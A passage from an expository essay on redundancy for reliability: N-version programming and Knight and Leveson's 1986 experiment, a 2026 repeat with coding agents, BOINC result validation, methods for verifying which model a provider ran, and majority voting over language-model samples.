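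The errors were unevenly spread. Of the altitudes that Smiley checked, 14 of 115 were wrong at latitude 30° and 58 of 117 at latitude 31°. He suspected that different computers had worked on different latitudes. A sample from the best computer's pages would have made the whole book look more accurate than it was.

One mistake also survived all the tests in the fourth volume of the project's natural logarithms. Yvonne Settle of the Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City reported it in 1953, twelve years after publication. The logarithm was correct, but the number beside it was 9.2834 instead of 9.8234. None of the sums or the comparisons with Thompson included that column, which only lists the numbers in order. Subtracting neighbouring entries would have exposed the mistake, since they should all differ by 0.0001. Either nobody ran a difference check on such a simple column, or somebody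 swapped the digits after the last check.

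## Twenty-seven programs written to one specification

Gertrude Blanch distrusted repetition because people who use the same technique tend to make the same mistakes. Software engineers nevertheless returned to it in the late 1970s, hoping to make programs reliable enough for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the answer that most of them give. Hardware engineers already took majority votes among three copies of a circuit to guard against a part breaking. Copying a program doesn't guard against a bug, because every copy contains it, so the teams have to write different programs, much as Babbage wanted different arrangements of a formula on separate sets of cards.

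Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes some early uses. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Both systems could respond safely when the outputs disagreed, so neither needed a vote to decide which output to use.

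Some engineers also hoped to save on testing. They would run two versions on many inputs and assume the output was right whenever the versions agreed, so nobody would have to work out the correct answers. One proposal was to buy programs from hobbyists by mail order, on the theory that voting would make up for their poor quality.

All this depended on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that real programs would not, and designed an experiment to test this.

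### A million simulated radar tracks

The programming problem came from an aerospace company. Each program receives up to 100 points from a radar and determines whether to launch a missile to intercept whatever produced them. It tests fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results using rules that are also part of the input. It outputs 241 yes-or-no values, the last of which is the launch decision.

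Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another but let them consult any reference book. Students sent questions about the specification by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. The problem came from an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities that had troubled the programmers in that experiment. They also supplied a function for comparing numbers at limited precision, because programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order can disagree in the last digits.

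Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Finally, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. The runs used fifteen machines, on and off, from May to September 1984. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

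The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. The worst failed on 9,656 in a million. A program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing the 200 random tests required for acceptance.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate. If the rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on an input is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… and so on through all 27. Subtracting this from 1, along with the chance that exactly one fails, leaves the chance that two or more fail together. With the published failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255:

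| Programs failing on the same input | Expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | about 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | about 0.5 | 704 |

On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. If the programs failed independently, the number of inputs on which more than one failed should be about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above that. Knight and Leveson had set the threshold for rejecting independence at 2.33 standard deviations.

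Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because the two universities are about 3,000 miles apart and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had identified involved programs from both. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71 of them. One of those Irvine programs failed on only 427 inputs in total, so if failures were independent, it would be expected to share about 0.03 failures with the Virginia program.

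### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Some of the others were ordinary slips. One student wrote y[i] instead of y[j], and this mistake made the program use the height of the wrong point and caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults were generally subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but cosines change very slowly near 180 degrees. The cosines of 179.9 and 180 degrees differ by only about 0.0000015, so a comparison that ignores tiny differences may treat them as equal even though the angles are not. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

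Another shared fault concerned three points in a straight line. The angle at one of the points is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and 0 degrees if it is at an end, but more than one student tested for only one of these cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to mistakes in the code. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent mistakes. In others the mistakes looked unrelated, but the programs tended to fail on the same inputs because certain special cases cause difficulties in several parts of the problem. For example, three points that lie almost in a line could cause errors in one program's angle calculations and another's circle calculations. Bishop (1995), in *Review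 of Software Design Diversity*, reports that no single fault occurred in more than four programs, so different faults triggered by the same inputs help explain how eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, but in other experiments it was the main common source of errors. Bishop describes a German project on a reactor shutdown system in which only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' individual mistakes but few of those that came from the shared specification. In another project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. Comparing the programs revealed seven faults, all caused by gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. The teams had often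 read the ambiguous passages differently, so five of the faults occurred in only one program.

### Some inputs are harder than others

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why separately written programs should tend to fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to a specification. For an input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on x. If we pick two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x). We picked them separately, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

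rate at which both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E means the average over inputs, so E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, and its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from input to input. It is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, in which case it is zero, so two programs picked this way usually fail together more often than independent programs would.

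Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and about 0.5% fail on each of the rest. The average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. But the hard inputs alone contribute 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is 25 times as much. In the formula for two workers at the start of the report, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

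Voting does not help much here either. On an input that half of all programs get wrong, a majority of three is wrong half the time, just like a single program. The three-version system therefore fails on about 0.51% of inputs, compared with 1% for one program and 0.03% for three independent ones. Adding more versions cannot bring the rate below 0.5%. If 70% of programs get an input wrong, voting raises the failure rate on it from 70% to 78%, because that is how often at least two of three programs will fail.

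The difficulty can also come from the structure of the problem. Bishop gives the example of an output that is "yes" if at least one of several conditions holds. If a program wrongly finds that one condition holds, its output is wrong only when none of the conditions actually holds, and those inputs are the same for every version.

Suppose the other conditions are all false on one input in ten, and two programs each get the remaining condition wrong 1% of the time, independently. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail on 0.001%, ten times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent. The launch problem has many steps of this kind, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case. He estimates that in such a problem the effect could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred, and the observed excess was about tenfold.

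However, Bishop also describes a later NASA experiment with twenty programs for an inertial guidance system, in which this effect could have had little influence. Many of the programs contained nearly identical faults, and the average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single version.

### Making the programs differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs drawn from the same pool. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller considered what happens if two teams use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. With θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) for the two methods,

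rate at which both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example, both programs found the same 1% of inputs hard. Suppose instead that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, on which the other method never fails, and that the average failure rate of each is still 1%:

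| Which inputs are hard | Rate at which both fail |
|---|---|
| The same 1% for both methods | 0.25% |
| Independent failures | 0.01% |
| A different 1% for each method | 0.0026% |

Negative correlation does occur in real programs. In a follow-up to the English, Norwegian and Finnish project, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than independence predicts, and others far less. In the most negatively correlated pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never be wrong at the same time. This happened by chance, though a designer could try to arrange it.

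Simply asking for different programs is less reliable. Bishop found that the choice of programming language made little difference to how often versions shared faults from the specification or design. Writing several specifications adds the risk that their meanings differ slightly, in which case correct programs may disagree.

It takes less work to keep one program and change its data. Paul Ammann and Knight tried this on some of the launch programs, as described in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). They moved each radar point a tiny distance in a random direction, which should not matter if the radar is imprecise, and ran the same program again. The second run helps if the move takes the input out of the region where the program fails. These regions varied greatly in size. To map two of them, on a scale from −40 to 40, Ammann and Knight needed measuring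 points 0.2 units apart for the first and 0.000001 units apart for the second. A small move will usually take the input out of the second, much smaller region, but seldom out of the first.

### Avizienis and his colleagues object

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the 1986 experiment for years. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes these objections at length, but Knight and Leveson chose which passages to include.

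The critics mainly complained that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of proper N-version programming. Avizienis thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of inputs and the average group of three on 20%, although the inputs may have been unusually difficult. Knight and Leveson also mentioned an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program tended to fail on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience. This is only one case, and an experiment with professional teams would have been more convincing.

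The critics also pointed to their own flight-control experiment, in which six two-person teams had used six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But Knight and Leveson had counted how often programs failed on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are different, and the critics had published no such count. The critics' own measure, the share of faults that were identical, was also less reassuring after acceptance, when testing revealed five more faults, including another identical pair.

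Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two of its members failed, even if their wrong outputs were different. Joseph objected that the system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has failed too. Their position makes sense for an aircraft about to land, which needs an answer. Joseph's makes sense for someone who only wants a warning that a result may be wrong, since two different wrong outputs provide one. The distinction did not matter in this experiment. When Knight and Leveson's group repeated the votes separately for each of the 241 values, the results were identical. Each value is only a yes or a no, so two programs that get the same value wrong always agree.

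Avizienis and Lyu also thought the launch problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which made the programs more alike. A detailed specification leaves less room for misreading, but it gives every team the same method, including any mistakes in it.

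The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from the NASA experiment with twenty programs, whose developers had used a process close to the one the critics recommended. Eckhardt's team, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Bishop still credits the stricter process with improvements. In a later flight-control experiment that used it, the programs shared fewer faults, and the average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as a single version.

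### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Voting was still worthwhile in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not claim that N-version programming was useless. In their data, the average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, that group would have failed on about one.

Hatton (1997) asked in *N-version design versus one good version* whether money would be better spent on one very good program than on several versions. He concluded that several versions were significantly more reliable, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. By the figures above, a single launch program would have to be about 18 times as reliable as the average one to match a vote among three. Eight of the 27 programs were that reliable, including the six that never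 failed, but Knight and Leveson could identify them only with a million tests and the gold program.

Hatton's argument depends on voting staying about as useful when the individual programs improve. The German reactor project gives some reason to doubt this, because testing first removed the unshared faults, which are the ones a vote can correct. The later flight-control experiment suggests the opposite, since its programs were better than NASA's and also gained more from voting. The projects involved different problems and teams, so neither settles the question.

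The benefit is very hard even to measure for the most critical systems. US aviation rules require certain failures to be so rare that engineers take the limit to be one per billion hours of operation, or about one every 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level. A designer who multiplies the failure rates of two programs to reach that limit is relying on the same independence assumption that failed in 1986.

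### Coding agents write the launch program

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them write, run and correct programs. The new experiment used five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models in total. Each model had to write the program from the original specification once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs and were then tested on a million more.

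Most of the 48 programs were excellent, and 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they had failed independently. In 1986 the observed number was ten times the expected one, but comparing the two ratios makes the agents look better than they should, because one poor program raised the expected number. It failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps between it and the others account for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. Among the Pascal programs alone, the observed number was 155 times the expected one.

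The agreement between failing programs was also remarkably exact. Ron and colleagues compared the 21 programs that failed at least once, pair by pair, and counted the pairs that failed on precisely the same inputs:

| Pairs of failing programs | Pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
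| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |

These counts are possible only if sixteen of the 21 programs failed on exactly the same set of inputs. Changing the language or the agent system helped a little, but more than half of the pairs still matched perfectly. The agent systems ran different models, so changing the system also changed the model.

Most of the shared failures came from calculating the wrong circle. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. In two of them, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest such circle has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The circle through all three has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty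 programs report that they do not.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. For the circles, difficulty seems the better explanation, because the agents used a formula that is correct for only some triangles. Ambiguity contributed to a rarer fault, because two ways of testing an angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires. The four students who compared cosines in 1986 made much the same mistake.

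Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average group's vote was wrong on 131 inputs, while the average single program failed on 387. Much of this gain came from outvoting the one poor program, without which the average for single programs would have been about 173. The vote was never wrong in 68% of the groups, while 56% of single programs never failed. No group was wrong on more than 419 inputs, so voting protected well against an unusually bad program but much less against the common mistake about circles.

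Choosing a better model could have helped more than mixing several. All eleven accepted Codex programs were free of failures, so combining one of them with two programs that had the circle fault would have produced a worse system than using it alone. But a user would have needed a trustworthy reference program to know that Codex was the right choice, and a user who had one would have had little need for the other programs.

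Language models can also produce variants of an existing program. Galapagos, an earlier system by Ron and colleagues, does this and guarantees that the variants behave like the original. Because of this guarantee, the variants cannot correct a wrong formula in the original.

The 2026 experiment used only one prompt, and each combination of model and language produced only one program. It therefore doesn't show whether a different prompt would make the programs fail on different inputs. Rewording the specification would still leave the tempting circle formula available. Littlewood and Miller's analysis suggests prescribing different methods instead. One agent could use geometry while another searched numerically for the centre that minimises the greatest distance to any of the three points. For the points above, the search would find the centre (5, 0) and a radius of 5 without using the formula.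 It might make small errors when the points only just fit, but mostly on inputs other than those where the formula fails.

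## Repeated computation on machines nobody trusts

Running the same program on two computers can reveal a fault in one of the computers, but not a bug in the program. Volunteer computing projects rely on this when they split a large scientific calculation into jobs and send them to the home computers of strangers who have installed a free program. Most of these projects use a platform called BOINC. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reports about 700,000 active devices in some 30 projects.

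These devices return wrong results for several reasons. *SETI@home* (2025) describes a project that used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope data for signals from other civilisations. Some of the computers overheated, often because their owners had set the processors to run faster than the manufacturer intended. Some versions of the program had bugs. Volunteers earned credit for finished jobs and competed on public leader boards, and some hacked the system to claim credit for jobs they had not done.

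### Two matching results

BOINC normally sends each job to two unrelated computers. If their results agree, the project accepts them. If not, BOINC sends the job to a third computer and keeps trying more until enough results match or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. Each project decides how many results it needs. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, required three at first and two after a year, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). The matching results had to come from computers with different owners.

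Two computers that are working correctly can return slightly different numbers for the same calculation, because processors and mathematical software round differently. SETI@home therefore treated two results as equal if their frequencies were within 0.1 hertz and their signal strengths within 1%.

Some simulations magnify tiny numerical differences between computers so much that no sensible tolerance would make correct results match. For these simulations, BOINC can send all copies of a job to computers of the same type, an option called homogeneous redundancy. *Validation problems (update)* (valterc, 2014) reports that the administrator of an Italian project turned this option on after correct results from Windows computers failed to match correct results from other machines. The disadvantage is that if one type of computer has a faulty mathematical library, all copies of the job will return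 the same error.

Matching is also weak evidence when most jobs have the same answer. If a project tests whether large numbers are prime, a cheat can report "not prime" every time and will usually match an honest computer. Anderson's remedy is to have the program also return intermediate results, which a cheat cannot guess. The SETI@home program always returned its best candidate signals, even if none was strong enough to count, so there was always something to compare.

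Doing every job twice halves a project's capacity. Scientists could accept this because the computing was so cheap, with volunteers paying for the electricity. Anderson estimated that a typical large project cost about $100,000 a year to run, while renting the same computing power from Amazon would have cost $42 million.

BOINC can avoid most of the duplication by tracking each computer's reliability. Once a computer has returned enough matching results in a row, BOINC duplicates only some of its jobs, and fewer as the run of matches grows. BOINC keeps separate records for different versions of the program, because a computer's main processor may be reliable when its graphics processor is not. At SETI@home, this selective duplication reduced the loss of capacity from 50% to a few percent. MilkyWay@home planned to check each computer at a rate equal to its measured error rate, but never less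 than 10%.

Checking fewer results saves work, but an isolated error can easily get through, as it could when Prony's computers checked only every fifth or tenth result. The method therefore works well only if computers with a good record remain reliable.

### How often the computers were wrong

*Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) measured errors in a BOINC project over three months. It focused on about 600 computers that had each done more than a week of work. On average, 0.2% of a computer's results were corrupt, and the worst computer got almost 10% wrong. About 35% of the computers returned at least one corrupt result, but a tenth of those computers produced 70% of the errors.

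Kondo and colleagues calculated that excluding every computer that had ever made a mistake would have discarded about 40% of the project's valid work. Excluding only the worst tenth of those computers would have removed 70% of the errors and discarded less than 5% of the valid work.

They also found that one computer's errors were not correlated with another's, which is the main reason replication suits volunteer computing. In the launch experiment, separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, but an overheated processor in one house does not make one in another house fail on the same job.

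If each computer gets 0.2% of jobs wrong, independently of the others, at least two of three are wrong on about 12 jobs in a million. Kondo and colleagues give 4 in a million, which is the chance that two particular computers are both wrong. Their example allows at most a 1% chance of any error in 1,000 jobs, or about 10 errors per million jobs, so the lower figure meets the limit but the higher one exceeds it. Both figures assume that wrong results always match. Random errors rarely do, so the true rate of undetected errors should be much lower.

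Kondo and colleagues identified errors by checking whether each file had the right format and plausible values, so they would have missed wrong values that looked reasonable. They also found that a computer's error rate tended to change over time, so a good record is a less reliable guide to its future results.

### The same program on every computer

In early 2006 the BBC and climateprediction.net, a project based at Oxford, asked the public to help simulate the climate up to 2080. Some 200,000 people pledged their computers (Hopkin, 2006, *Computer glitch hits climate prediction project*). Each computer ran a slightly different scenario, but all used the same faulty file.

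The file was supposed to specify man-made emissions of sulphates, which form particles that cool the climate. Because of the fault, the models read in far too little sulphate and warmed too quickly. The project explained in *Error discovered in the BBC Climate Change Experiment* (2006) that it discovered this only because the same fault made models crash when they reached the simulated year 2013. Correcting the error delayed the results by about two months.

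Running every scenario twice would have produced the same excessive warming both times. Spiked's *Climate change* (2006) reported that Myles Allen, the project's leader, pointed out that the runs did show the effect of global warming without the cooling particles. The volunteers' computers had apparently worked properly, but they ran a different experiment from the one the scientists had intended.

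A project therefore has to test the program separately. The SETI@home team ran theirs on artificial data containing known signals and on a recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, whose frequency and motion they knew. They also transmitted a signal into the Arecibo telescope through a hole in its reflector.

The program found Voyager, but the test also illustrates a weakness that comparing different computers' results would not expose. The program normally stopped after 30 detections to keep radio interference from filling the database. Without that limit, it made 1,058,290 detections in the same recording. Stopping early could cause a very strong extraterrestrial signal to be mistaken for interference, so *SETI@home* recommends a fuller search in future.

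### Checking which model answered

Many people use language models that run on someone else's computers. Some models have public weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, so any company can run them and sell access. A provider can save money by storing the weights less precisely or by using a smaller model, and the customer may not notice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a comparison of companies offering the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used external tools.

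The customer, or an auditor, can run the promised model on the same request and compare the outputs. A match is evidence that the promised model produced the output, but not that the output is correct, because the model can make the same mistake both times.

Even the first claim is hard to test, because identical requests to the same model often produce different text. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

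Providers process many customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch, the type of graphics processor (GPU) and the software can all change the order of the additions. The effects are usually tiny. But a language model scores each possible next piece of text, or token, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be different too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the model Qwen3-235B received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice turned off, and produced 80 different outputs.

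As in volunteer computing, a checker can either allow small differences or make the computers calculate in exactly the same way.

### Allowing for rounding

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Every 32 tokens, the fingerprint records the last layer's 128 largest values, which rounding affects least. The checker runs the promised model over the finished text and compares its values with the fingerprint. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once.

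The main test counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives their approximate size. The checker rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 do. Ong and colleagues found a wide gap between honest and altered runs:

| What the provider ran | Values with a different exponent |
|---|---|
| The promised model, on various GPUs and software | at most 28 |
| The promised model with a hidden instruction | at least 67 |
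| A different model | at least 125 |

The reported tests produced no false alarms and missed no changes, but smaller changes to the instructions or weights are harder to detect. The method only narrowly distinguished 8-bit calculations from 16-bit ones.

A provider can also get around the fingerprint by writing the answer with a small, cheap model and then running the promised model over it once to get the right values. The fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the answer, but not that the promised model wrote it.

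Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by also checking how the model chose each token. Most providers' software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, and in honest runs they choose the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest total in its own calculation. If the highest total is 8.31 and the provider's token has 8.29, rounding could explain the difference, but a total of 5 would be suspicious.

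One token proves little, so the checker averages the gaps over many. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B with several kinds of departure from the promised set-up. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, with false alarms limited to 1% of honest batches:

| Departure | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
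| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Slightly more randomness than promised | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method detected the extra randomness when both sides used the same equipment, but missed it on different GPUs because honest runs also varied between them. A simpler check, which measures the average probability of the provider's tokens, detected it even on different GPUs. But a provider using 4-bit weights can easily fool that check by adjusting the randomness until the average looks right.

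In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that offered the model Llama 3.1 8B. Two gave results close to what they advertised, and the other three differed more. At least two of those three used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A failed check may therefore result from a different set-up rather than a worse model or a dishonest company.

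The audit turned off random sampling, so it did not need a shared seed. A dishonest provider could pass it by using the promised model only for requests with sampling turned off. Checking ordinary requests requires the provider's cooperation, and customers can't use these methods at all if the developer keeps the weights private.

Checkers can examine a random sample of answers instead of every one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly with text generated on untrusted computers. Checkers used a method called TOPLOC to check batches of this text up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated them. They could save more time by checking only a random sample of batches. The computers' owners earned a reward for valid batches and a penalty for invalid ones. Since they did not know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to generate all of them honestly.

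### Two providers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) took the other approach and made the calculations identical. Its software, RepOps, fixes the order of the additions, so honest providers with different GPUs get the same result to the last bit. A client can then give the same task to two providers and treat any difference between their results as a fault.

If the results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole task. For a training run, the providers send short codes calculated from their intermediate results, which the referee compares to find the first training step where they disagree. The providers then send codes for the operations in that step, and the referee finds the first operation where they disagree. Both providers started that operation from the same numbers, so the referee only has to repeat that operation, which takes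 about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. De Prony's comparers could do much the same with two sheets by finding the first line that differed and repeating one addition.

This method, called refereed delegation, needs only one honest provider. Three dishonest providers who agree on a false result would win a majority vote against one honest provider, but the referee would rule against them. If all the providers are dishonest, the client will accept a wrong result. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers who are unlikely to collude or to have related faults, for example because they use the same data centre.

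Fixing the order of the additions slows the computation. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, generating text took 98% longer on one type of GPU, so running it with two providers takes about four times as much computing time as one ordinary run. That is still far less than a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the model correctly, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computing time as the run itself. The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU and with 32-bit numbers, whereas large models usually run on several GPUs and use numbers with fewer bits.

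### Faithful runs and correct answers

Checking that a model ran properly can prevent some wrong answers. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had gone unnoticed for weeks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the bug kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Comparing the model's outputs with those of a working copy could have exposed the bug.

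A correct answer can fail the check. Karvonen and colleagues found that models with minor set-up faults often chose the same token as the reference more than 95% of the time. Wrong answers can also pass. Suppose the provider runs the promised model, and it gives the base-10 logarithm of 19 as 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. If the checker repeats the run with the same random numbers, the model will almost certainly make the same mistake. New random numbers might produce a different answer, but that would test the model's consistency, not the provider's honesty.

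Refereed delegation can reject the correct answer. If one of two providers secretly uses a better model and gets the right result, 1.27875, the referee will trace the disagreement to the first operation that differs and rule against that provider, because the client asked for the other model's output.

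## Language models voting on an answer

Running a model on the same question again with new random numbers may avoid a chance error made in the first attempt. A user with the budget for many attempts can accept the most common answer. Researchers call this a majority vote even when the winning answer has less than half of the votes.

### One model asked many times

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning before each answer and choose tokens partly at random, so that its reasoning could differ between attempts. After 40 attempts, they counted only the final answers.

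In one example, a model has to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike ride. The first stop is after 20 miles, and the second is 15 miles before the end. When the model always chose the most likely token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its randomly sampled attempts reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Voting works well on such questions because different correct methods give the same number, while mistakes often give different ones.

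On a set of school word problems, Google's PaLM model got 56.5% right with a single answer and 74.4% with a vote among 40 answers. Five or ten attempts gave most of the gain. Voting usually helped in later tests too. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test on law and safety, voting raised the average scores of 18 of 20 models. Models that gave nearly the same answers every time gained little, since a vote can correct an answer only if other attempts disagree with it.

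The gains level off because many questions are settled early. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among K independent samples returns the model's most common answer with a probability of at least

1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the most common answer's lead over the next. With three possible answers and a lead of 30 percentage points, about 120 samples are enough to guarantee a probability of 99%. With a lead of 10 points, the guarantee takes about 1,060. Fewer samples usually suffice in practice, but the pattern is the same. Extra samples mainly affect questions on which two answers are nearly tied.

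### When the most common answer is wrong

The proof concerns the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer on 40% of samples and one particular wrong answer on 50%, and scatters the remaining 10% among other answers. Voting then makes things worse:

| Samples | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% |

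If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the wrong answer's lead grows by an average of 0.1 votes per sample. After 100 samples it leads by 10 votes on average, but the correct answer can still win by chance. After 1,000 it leads by about 100, and chance typically changes that lead by only about 30. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that whenever a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the probability that the vote picks the correct answer approaches zero as the number of samples grows. According to *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), this probability falls at least exponentially, and in this example it is below e^(−N(√0.5 − √0.4)²) for N samples.

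A less accurate model can do better in a vote if its mistakes vary. Suppose it gives the right answer in only 30% of samples and each of seven wrong answers in 10%. A vote among 100 samples is then correct more than 99% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

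These results are compatible because voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If a model is right on 20% of samples for three questions and 40% for a fourth, its average accuracy is 25%. If voting gets the first three wrong and the fourth right, the average is still 25%, even though accuracy fell on three of the four questions. Qwen's result is more informative because Llama was barely better than guessing. Neither result shows how often voting harms much stronger models.

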